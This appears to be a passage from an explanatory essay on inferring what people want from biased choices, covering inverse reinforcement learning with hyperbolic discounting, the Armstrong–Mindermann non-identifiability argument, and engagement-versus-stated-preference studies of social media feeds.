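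For example, suppose a gym member has no present bias and wastes $1 a day. Cancelling takes her no effort one day in sixty, when she happens to be passing the desk, and effort she values at $100 on any other day. She waits for the effortless day because waiting costs her only about $60 on average. Her delay looks the same as the naive member's. DellaVigna and Malmendier can reject this explanation only because they also know that cancelling takes a letter, and it is hard to believe that anyone would value the effort of sending one at $100 on 59 days out of sixty.

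Offers of commitment give a different kind of evidence. Suppose the gym offers a contract that makes members exercise after they join. A sophisticated person with reward function A would pay up to 1 for it on the day she signs, because she wouldn't join otherwise. A naive person with the same reward function would pay nothing, because she expects to exercise anyway. Someone with reward function C would also pay nothing, because she doesn't want to exercise. So a refusal to pay doesn't distinguish the naive person who wants to exercise from the person who just likes being a member.

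A small bonus for signing the binding contract would distinguish the naive person with reward function A from the person with reward function C. With a bonus of 0.25, the first thinks the binding contract is worth 1.25 and the ordinary one 1, so she signs. The second refuses, because the binding contract is worth only 0.75 to her. The bonus has to be small because anything over 0.5 would persuade her to sign too. Real people might also sign to please whoever made the offer, or refuse because they may fall ill, but the invented gym example leaves out these reasons.

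## A walker who stops at the doughnut shop: inferring preferences and biases together

In the hardest version of the gym example, the observer couldn't work out what the member wanted, even though he knew she was naive and knew exactly how she discounted the future. Observers of real people rarely know that much. They have to infer a person's biases from the same choices that are supposed to reveal her preferences.

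In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that infers a person's preferences and biases together. In their main example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. She starts along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was slightly closer to where she started. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone there, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A fixed ranking of the places can explain her route only as a mistake.

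### The model of the walker

In the model, a walker follows the Boltzmann rule with noise parameter α, so her chance of taking an action is proportional to exp(α × EU). EU is the value she expects from the action and everything that follows it:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the utility of taking action a in place s. Here s′ is the place she reaches next, and a′ is what she expects to do there. The delay d is zero for the action she takes now and increases by one with each step ahead she imagines, and k sets how steeply she discounts.

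Naive and sophisticated walkers differ only in how they predict their next choice, a′. The naive walker predicts it using a delay of d + 1, as though she would still see the doughnuts from a distance when she reached them. The sophisticated walker uses a delay of zero, because she knows she will be at the door.

In an invented example of how this produces Alice's route, the nearer doughnut shop is two steps from the start, the second is three steps along the route to the café, and the café is six steps from the start. A doughnut is worth 10 to Alice and the café 30, with k = 1 and no noise. At the start she compares 10/3 ≈ 3.3 for the nearer shop with 30/7 ≈ 4.3 for the café, so she sets off for the café. At the second shop she compares 10 for a doughnut now with 30/4 = 7.5 for the café, so she goes in.

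Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows she would stop at the second shop, so she takes a seven-step detour around it. The café is then worth 30/8, or 3.75, which still beats the nearer shop. Without the detour, she would go straight to the nearer shop for a doughnut.

Alice wouldn't have set off for the café if it had been worth much less to her, and she wouldn't have stopped on the way if it had been worth much more. The limits depend on how steeply she discounts:

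| k | Values of the café that produce Alice's route (doughnut = 10) |
|---:|---|
| 0.1 | none |
| 0.5 | 20 to 25 |
| 1 | 23.3 to 40 |
| 2 | 26 to 70 |

An observer therefore can't estimate the café's value without also estimating k. The program of Evans and colleagues tries a grid of combinations of utilities, k, α, type of chooser, and beliefs about which places are open. For each combination, it multiplies the probability that such a walker would take the observed route by a prior probability, using priors that are uniform within fixed limits. The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each combination.

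From Alice's route, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and values the café more than a doughnut, though not too much more. If the program also allows for false beliefs, another possible explanation is that she didn't know the nearer shop was open. Similarly, Beth may have made her detour because she was heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed, and then settled for the café.

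The researchers then gave the program three walks by one person. Two ended with doughnuts, and the third followed Beth's detour to the café. The program estimated a probability of 0.59, give or take 0.05, that this person prefers the café, even though she went there less often. Someone who prefers doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour, while someone who prefers the café may still give in to temptation on other days. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

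A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about three to two in favour of the café. It depends on the priors, and rises if they give less weight to very noisy choices.

### Fifty people and a drawing

Evans and colleagues tested the program by asking people to make the same inferences. In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's route on a three-point scale. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice had given in to temptation or that Beth had avoided it. The other three were that the walker wanted a change, a long walk or a doughnut. But the participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated only explanations that the researchers supplied.

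In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without having seen any earlier walks. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation for each route matched the people's, but temptation now ranked below mistaken beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better than the first.

The third experiment used the three walks, and 54% of the 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's probability of 0.59. They give a 95% margin of 7 points, but if each person answered once, 7 points is about one standard error and the margin should be about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with people guessing at random. A share of people is also different from a probability, because if everyone had shared the program's belief and given their best guess,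 all 50 would have chosen the café.

The experiments show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and find the program's explanations natural, but they can't show that the program is right about what Alice wants, because she is fictional and has no real preferences to check. Human judges may also share a mistake. The office workers in Amsterdam misjudged even their own appetite for chocolate a week ahead. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work.

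### The same walk with opposite wants

The program's conclusions also depend on which explanations its designers include. For example, they rule out negative values of α. A walker with noise parameter −α and utilities −U would take every route with the same probability as one with α and U, because the two minus signs cancel. The first walker would dislike the café more than doughnuts and tend to choose whatever she disliked most. If the priors gave (α, U) and (−α, −U) equal probability, the program would rate the café and the doughnuts equally likely to be her favourite, whatever she did.

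Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the complete rule, biases included, that turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. At least five combinations produce exactly what Alice does:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
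|---|---|
| Pursues rewards, with a hyperbolic discounter's biases | The café more than doughnuts |
| Does what that planner would do for the opposite rewards | The opposite |
| Does what Alice does, whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |

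The fourth row is the construction that timtyler used on LessWrong to turn any model of a person into a utility maximiser.

These combinations predict the same behaviour from Alice in every situation, observed or not, so more observations can't separate them. This is worse than the problem at the gym, because any reward function will fit her behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner.

It seems natural to reply that the first row is the simplest explanation and that we should prefer it for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

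1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour. A program for any planner and reward function therefore becomes a program for the behaviour with one short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the behaviour itself.
2. A program for the behaviour becomes the third row of the table by adding "ignore the rewards and do this". The fourth and fifth rows also take only short additions. All three are therefore close to the shortest explanations possible.
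3. Any explanation becomes its opposite by reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner, which again takes only a short instruction.

A believable account of a person, by contrast, has to describe each of her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proving it, that any such account is considerably longer than the third row. They also argue that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even in one person from one occasion to the next, so behaviour alone can't determine the right account.

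The step about opposites is weaker than it looks. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in an explanation's program halves the explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter one by about a thousand to one. The theorem limits how large the difference can be but not which explanation it favours, and the difference depends on the programming language. Simplicity might therefore favour the sensible explanation over its opposite, but the argument doesn't guarantee this.

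To choose among the rows, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't get these from behaviour alone. Evans and colleagues assume that α is positive, that rewards come from places to eat, and that discounting and false beliefs are the only systematic biases. People make similar assumptions about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

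Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help an observer infer her preferences. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand stays in the game. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose it to her opponent because she hopes to seduce him. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in when they are better than even, she wants the money. If she estimates them from his confidence and stays in when they are worse than even, she wants him to win. But to use this evidence, the observer must already know which part of her thinking represents the chance of winning.

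### Learning a bias from examples

An observer might learn a bias from data instead of choosing one in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated walkers in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each maze carried a reward or a penalty. One walker planned perfectly, and five each had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for twelve walkers in all.

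They compared several methods of inferring the rewards. Two used a neural network as the planner, one assuming that the walker planned perfectly and the other that it followed the Boltzmann rule. In a third, the network first learned the walker's way of planning from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A fourth had no known rewards. It started with a network that planned perfectly, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the walker's moves. They also tried an exact calculation that assumed nearly perfect planning and used no network for the planner.

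To score each method, they let a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected:

| Method | Naive walker | Noisy naive walker | Average of all twelve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 86.4% | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rule | 74.4% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 91.1% | 98.5% | 89.5% |
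| Network, no known rewards | 87.5% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation, assumes nearly perfect planning | 96.1% | 47.7% | 71.9% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit, because the exact calculation collected 98.1% of the reward for the perfect walker and learning collected only about 87%. Their full results support this only for walkers without noise. For noisy walkers, learning from known rewards beat the exact calculation in five cases out of six, often by a wide margin. An exact calculation that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done even better.

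The exact calculation did well with the noise-free naive walker even though it ignored her hyperbolic discounting. Shah and colleagues suggest that such results occur because an observer who assumes perfect planning can still identify the best square if the walker eventually reaches it, and knowing that square is enough to collect most of the reward. Alice never reaches the café, so this inference would fail for her.

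They also tried the fourth method without starting the network as a perfect planner. For all twelve walkers, this version predicted moves in mazes with new walls better than any other method. For the naive walker it got 71% of moves right, against 62% for the version that started as a perfect planner. But a planner acting on the rewards it inferred collected only 2.6% of the maximum. As one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the network had found a combination of planner and rewards that fitted the moves well but got the rewards wrong.

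The best method needs tasks in which the observer already knows what people want. An experimenter can create such tasks by paying people for points in a game. The method also assumes that people have the same bias in the game as elsewhere, which seems doubtful since people show more present bias about work than about money.

### A bias that helps

A bias that the observer knows about can make someone's preferences easier to infer. If a walker who doesn't discount the future goes to the café, the observer learns only that the café is worth more to her than a doughnut. It could be worth 11 or 1,000. If he knows that Alice is naive with k = 1, he can infer from her route that the café is worth between 23.3 and 40 to her, although she never reaches it.

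*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses optimism as an example. A rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows her preference.

Suppose the rewards are worth 4 and 1, falling into the hole is worth −10, and anyone who goes for either reward has an even chance of falling. Going for the larger reward is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who puts the chance of falling at one in ten expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from the larger reward and −0.1 from the smaller, so she goes for the larger. An observer who knows about her optimism can tell which reward she prefers. An observer who thinks she is rational will infer the same preference, but will wrongly conclude that the larger reward is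 worth more than 10 to her.

The maze results fit this idea, although Shah and colleagues didn't design the experiments to test it. When the network learned from known rewards, it inferred rewards that yielded 98.5% of the maximum for the noisy naive walker and 98.8% for the noisy sophisticated one, but only 91.4% for the noisy walker with no other bias. The figure for the noisy overconfident walker was lower still, at 79.2%, so not every bias helped.

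### How far ahead people look

Most of this work uses simulated people, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people. In one task, 52 people crossed a simulated road on foot, and in another, 47 people drove along a simulated highway and tried to overtake other cars.

The method builds on one that trains two networks against each other. The first learns to distinguish people's actions from simulated ones, and the second learns to produce actions that the first classifies as people's. The inferred reward function is part of the first network. The standard version assumes that people consider all future rewards, however distant, and discount them at a constant rate.

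Kim and colleagues replaced this single planner with several that plan different distances ahead. A planner that plans five steps ahead adds up the expected rewards over those steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. All the planners share one reward function. Another network weights the planners according to the situation, so the model can, for example, plan less far ahead when a car is close.

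They tested the models on episodes that they had kept out of the fitting. The table gives the proportion of actions for which each model's most likely prediction was correct:

| Model | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One foresight for all situations | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture that stays fixed during an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
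| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The full model improved on the standard method by about ten percentage points in the first task and nine in the second. Letting foresight vary within an episode accounted for three of the ten points and four of the nine. The rest came from other changes, including the limit on foresight itself.

The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The correlation between the rewards from the standard method and those from the new one was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. When the researchers reran the same method from a different random start, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for driving. So changing the model of foresight altered the inferred rewards only a little more than repeating the analysis did. The new method predicts people better mainly because it models their planning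 better, so the improvement gives little reason to think that it infers their preferences more accurately.

Direct imitation also predicted behaviour well without modelling what people want. It predicted best in the first task and tied for best in the second with a simple rule based on the time to a collision, which doesn't model what people want either.

We can still learn something from a reward function that we can't learn from imitation. Kim and colleagues sorted the moments in the crossing task into ten kinds of situation. The inferred reward was higher for walking forward than for standing still in all ten, but in six of them people stood still more often. It makes sense to separate wants from actions in this way, because someone who wants to cross a road often has to wait for cars. But the game awarded points for forward progress, so an observer who had read the rules would already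 have known that people wanted to move forward.

It isn't clear that the inferred foresight measures anything in people's minds either. People whose foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer significant after adjusting for their game scores. More impulsive people shortened their foresight more near a car when crossing the road and lengthened it more when driving. Only the driving result was statistically significant, and the driving measure changed considerably from one training run to the next. Kim and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the same person is put under time pressure to see whether the inferred foresight falls.

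### Drivers who haven't noticed the ice

Someone may also plan well but leave something out of the plan. If a driver crosses a patch of ice, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that she doesn't mind ice, but she may not have noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. She chooses which ones to attend to by weighing their usefulness for the plan against the effort of keeping them in mind. Habit also affects how likely she is to notice each type of object.

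The researchers assumed that the observer knew the rewards and was trying to infer these habits. They simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated each one's habits from 125 drives. The estimates were accurate for ice and traffic cones but poor for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried the largest penalty, 100 points, so drivers had a strong reason to attend to parked cars whatever their habits were, and their driving revealed least about those habits.

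They also applied an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method to the drives of someone who tended to overlook ice. The method could account for the drives only by adding a reward for driving on ice. A driver simulated with that reward was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach her destination. She crossed the first of two ice patches and mostly avoided the second, whereas the original driver had crossed them about equally often. Here the observer would see from the poor fit that something was wrong with his assumptions. But Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of extra reward. The 0/1 reward function in the table of Alice's possible wants would have fitted the drives perfectly, so the observer would have had no sign of a problem.

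They later recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. They haven't yet tried the method on people or tried to infer rewards and attention together.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Evans and colleagues let the walker be wrong about which places are open, but assume she knows how much she would enjoy each one. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, drop that assumption. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before she discovers she likes thrillers most. They ask what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning, and prove results for two kinds of learner.

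The first kind learns well in the minimal sense that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can identify her favourite but can't in general learn anything else about her preferences. If she watches a thriller every night, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. She loses nothing by watching thrillers in either case, so both preferences are consistent with successful learning.

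The second kind of viewer gradually comes to follow the Boltzmann rule, choosing better options more often but never exclusively. Her choices reveal how much she likes each genre. Suppose β = 1 and she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. The difference in reward is then ln(60/30), or 0.69, between thrillers and comedies, and ln(30/10), or 1.10, between comedies and documentaries.

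If she chose at random for the first 100 films and followed these percentages for the next 900, an observer who counted all 1,000 would estimate the differences at about 0.64 and 0.90. The early choices make her seem more indifferent than she is, but their effect fades as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the error for learners like her if the observer knows β.

Both results assume that the viewer's true reward for each genre stays the same while she learns it. If she develops a taste for thrillers by watching them, or gets tired of them, her choices may look just like those of someone learning a fixed preference.

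## Social media users: what clicks say about what people want

Social media companies record what millions of people look at and use this to decide what to show them next. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), such programs treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. This very simple model of behaviour cannot represent someone who watches an hour of videos and wishes she hadn't.

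A click is an imperfect measure of interest even when a user has no conflicting desires. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people looked at versions of a popular Reddit feed with the posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of engagement by about 40%, but did not lower people's opinion of the post. For example, if half of users would engage with a post at the top, only about 37% would engage with it in the lower position. A company can correct for this by varying the order at random, but correcting for users' conflicting desires is harder.

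### A bonus and a limit

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) set out to measure how much of people's social media use comes from habit and how much from poor self-control. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and 1,933 of them made up the final sample. Participants installed an app that recorded their Android phone use. They spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

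The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus for using these six apps less. The bonus period lasted three weeks, and participants heard about it three weeks before it began. They earned $50 for each hour by which their average daily use fell below a benchmark close to their earlier average, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour of use they cut.

| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
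|---|---:|
| After the announcement, before the bonus | −5 minutes |
| During the bonus | −56 minutes |
| First period after the bonus | −19 minutes |
| Second period after the bonus | −12 minutes |

Nobody was earning a bonus in the last two periods, and the people who had earned one earlier were chosen at random, so the remaining difference must come from what people did during the bonus. Allcott and colleagues call this habit, meaning that past use raises present desire, as in Becker and Murphy's model of smoking. Habit in this sense can arise without craving, because people may have lost touch with friends online or found something else they liked doing.

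The researchers also let a random 60% of participants, chosen separately from the bonus group, set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day. Most people who reached a limit either had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes for more time or couldn't get any more that day. The limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks, although participants spent about half of this time on other apps on their phones.

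A person with a habit but no self-control problem, like Becker and Murphy's smoker, has no reason to set such a limit. The limits therefore measure the gap between what people choose in advance and what they choose at the time. This gap resembles present bias, although Allcott and colleagues model it as extra value that the apps have at the moment of use, not with the β of the β-δ model. In the final three weeks, 78% of the people who could set limits still had limits that would have reduced their original use. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

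Participants predicted quite accurately that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. But they barely cut down in advance, even though doing so would have made the bonus easier to earn. The researchers estimated that this early response was only 12% of what fully forward-looking people would have shown, so people can know about a habit without acting on that knowledge. Participants were also slightly naive about their self-control. Those with neither bonus nor limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, a much smaller error than the gym-goers seem to have made.

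### From 16% to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the use of these apps. The limits removed about half that share, and the rest of the estimate comes from their model of habit.

In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Using the apps less today makes them less attractive later, so the full effect should take time to build up. The bonus shows how strong this process is. Its effect fell from 56 minutes to 19 and then to 12, and the model that fits these numbers implies that each minute of daily use, kept up indefinitely, creates enough desire for another 0.49 minutes. Removing 24.3 minutes of tempted use should therefore eventually remove

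24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

which is 31% of 153.

The data don't show this build-up. By the same equations, the effect of the limits should have grown to about 41 minutes a day in the final three weeks, but it was 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. Either is possible, but the experiment directly supports a figure of around 16%, while the 31% depends on a build-up that the limits group didn't show.

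The 31% estimate could also be too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but some remained if people often overrode them. Most of the researchers' alternative estimates were higher. On the other hand, their volunteers were not typical of American adults, the experiment took place early in the pandemic, and the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use.

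The loss from overuse can be small even when overuse makes up a large share of use. Using a simple calculation, Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. They don't fully assess whether people would be better off, because they can't tell whether past use is good or bad for people. The bonus slightly improved a combined measure of well-being, mainly through better concentration, but had no clear effect on happiness.

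### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Platforms are often accused of keeping people scrolling to earn advertising money. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform that only wants to make its users happy can also keep them scrolling, if it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

In their model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Each post she wants to see is worth v to her, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each post there is a chance q that she wants more, and once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. But each post also has a chance p of appealing so strongly to her impulsive self that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content, as with potato chips. On average,

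posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts she wants, and the second covers those she views after she has had enough. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
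| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen her visit from five posts to eight. One raises the visit's value to her from 5 to 8, and the other lowers it from 5 to 2. A platform that records only the length of her visits can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps making its content more moreish, her visits get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and then she suddenly quits. This may be why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

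Time spent can be a good guide to what users value. In some cases, as content gets more moreish, both the time a user spends and the value she gets rise at first. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises time can be worth less to the user than the best available for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per post, like a long series of videos on something that one short video could have taught her.

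The platform can tell moreish content from valuable content if it collects evidence besides clicks. It could ask people after a visit whether they were glad they had stayed. It could also insert reminders to take a break, which give people who have had enough a chance to leave. People who still want more will carry on, so if many leave after a reminder, the content is probably moreish.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to real users, and it leaves out habit. In the model, a user's deliberate self foresees exactly how her impulsive self will behave. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment came fairly close to that foresight, but someone who keeps underestimating how often she will visit an app could go on opening it even though it isn't worth it to her.

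### When people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose that a platform should learn from when people return, rather than from what they do during a visit. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that a visit that satisfies an impulse may bring someone back soon, but that its influence fades quickly. A useful visit goes on bringing her back for longer. They write the rate at which a user visits as

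base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁·b₁·e^(−b₁t) + a₂·b₂·e^(−b₂t))

where t is the time since each past visit. The impulsive effect of a visit leads to a₁ further visits on average and fades at rate b₁. The lasting effect leads to a₂ further visits and fades at the slower rate b₂.

For example, suppose an evening of celebrity gossip and an evening of bicycle repair videos each lead to 0.4 further visits, the first through impulse and the second through lasting value. With b₁ = 2 per day and b₂ = 0.1 per day, 86% of the visits due to the gossip come within a day, compared with 10% of those due to the repair videos. Half of the visits due to the repair videos come more than a week later. A platform that just counted return visits would rate the two evenings equally, but one that also recorded when the visits came could distinguish them.

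Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits will separate the two effects. They then tested the method on simulated users, who got much more value from its recommendations than from recommendations based on engagement. The simulated users came from a model with the method's assumptions built in, so the test shows only that the method works when those assumptions are true.

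The main assumption is doubtful for real users. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their experience. In *Digital Addiction*, three weeks of lower use still affected how much people used social media three to six weeks later. If impulsive use also creates a habit that lasts this long, the method could count the habit as value. A platform could check by asking some users whether they were glad they came back.

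### Feeds built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues compared clicks with stated preferences on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the program's choices slightly better than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the latest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The program chose angrier tweets and more tweets that attacked political opponents. So engagement gave some indication of what these users said they wanted, but it seems to have been a worse guide for politics than for other subjects.

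The researchers also built a simulated feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the program's feed, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the program's feed. There may have been few polite tweets from the other side among the twenty, half of which were selected for engagement.

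*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults. They said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The news feeds they arranged themselves resembled the feeds that would have maximised their engagement less than random feeds did. Unlike the Twitter users, the young adults didn't reduce their exposure to the other political side.

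How researchers ask about preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some people described what they wanted in an interview, and the researchers built a feed from their answers. Participants preferred this feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. Others set their preferences manually in a structured form, and they preferred the resulting feed only slightly more often than the baseline, 33% against 28%. People may know what they want but be unable to express it in a form.

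Some of the gap between what people click on and what they want may come from inertia rather than temptation. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted people to choose which news pages to follow. The pages they followed then matched their stated preferences more closely and were less politically slanted, and the reduction in slant lasted. A prompt to choose would probably have helped less if people had been following their old pages because they couldn't resist them. It seems more likely that many had never got round to changing them.

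Other recent field experiments tested the political effects of feed ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave users of X, formerly Twitter, the platform's own ranking or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the platform's ranking increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days and found that the amount of partisan hostility in a feed affected how people felt about their political opponents. In a larger experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on three platforms for six months and reduced the average hostility between political groups.

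These results don't settle whether clicks or stated preferences are the better guide to what people want, because a feed can make people less hostile without being the feed they want. A more direct test would give people a feed ranked by engagement for one month and a feed ranked by their own stated preferences for another, in random order. They could then choose which to keep and say how much they would have to be paid to accept the other.

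### Which choices should count

What people say they want can also be misleading. They can easily tell a researcher that they want more foreign news, because they don't have to read it, just as the office workers in Amsterdam found it easier to choose fruit for next week than for today. People also may not know what they would enjoy. Before the film viewer discovered thrillers, she would not have asked for them, and a service that showed her only what she asked for might have kept her from learning that she liked them.

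The time limits in *Digital Addiction* are better evidence of what people want than a survey answer, because people had to live with them and many kept them for weeks. But even a carefully set limit shows only what someone wanted when she set it. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that one could describe their user as having two conflicting sets of preferences. They choose to treat the deliberate self's preferences as her "actual" ones, and their conclusions about her welfare depend on that choice.

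In the example with more moreish content, the user views three posts after her deliberate self has had enough. The time she loses on them lowers the value of her visit by 3, from 5 to 2. But if we also count her impulsive self's pleasure, and it is worth 1.5 per extra post, the visit is worth 5 + 3 × (1.5 − 1) = 6.5. The same change to the feed then makes her better off. Her behaviour is identical in both calculations, so we couldn't use any record of it to determine which is right.

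The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. Suppose that on Sunday Priya wants to spend 30 minutes on Instagram on Monday evening, but on Monday evening she wants to spend 60, and that at both times she likes an amount less the further it is from the one she wants. On both days, she would choose 30 minutes over 20, and 60 over 90. By this rule, 20 minutes is too little for her and 90 is too much, but the rule doesn't rank the amounts from 30 to 60.

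Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If Priya thought on Monday that she had been scrolling for ten minutes when it had been forty, we have a reason to give that choice less weight. If she knew the time and was enjoying herself, we need another reason to side with Sunday's Priya. That reason might be that she was calmer on Sunday or had her whole week in view. A critic could answer that on Sunday she didn't face having to stop in the middle of a conversation with a friend.

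A platform might try to avoid the question by letting Priya set her own limits. This respects her choice more than changing her feed without asking, but it still favours the choice she makes first. On Monday, she can override the limit she set on Sunday if she can remove it instantly, but she is bound by it if she can't remove it at all. Making her wait a few minutes for more time gives some weight to both days' choices, but somebody still has to decide how long the wait should be.
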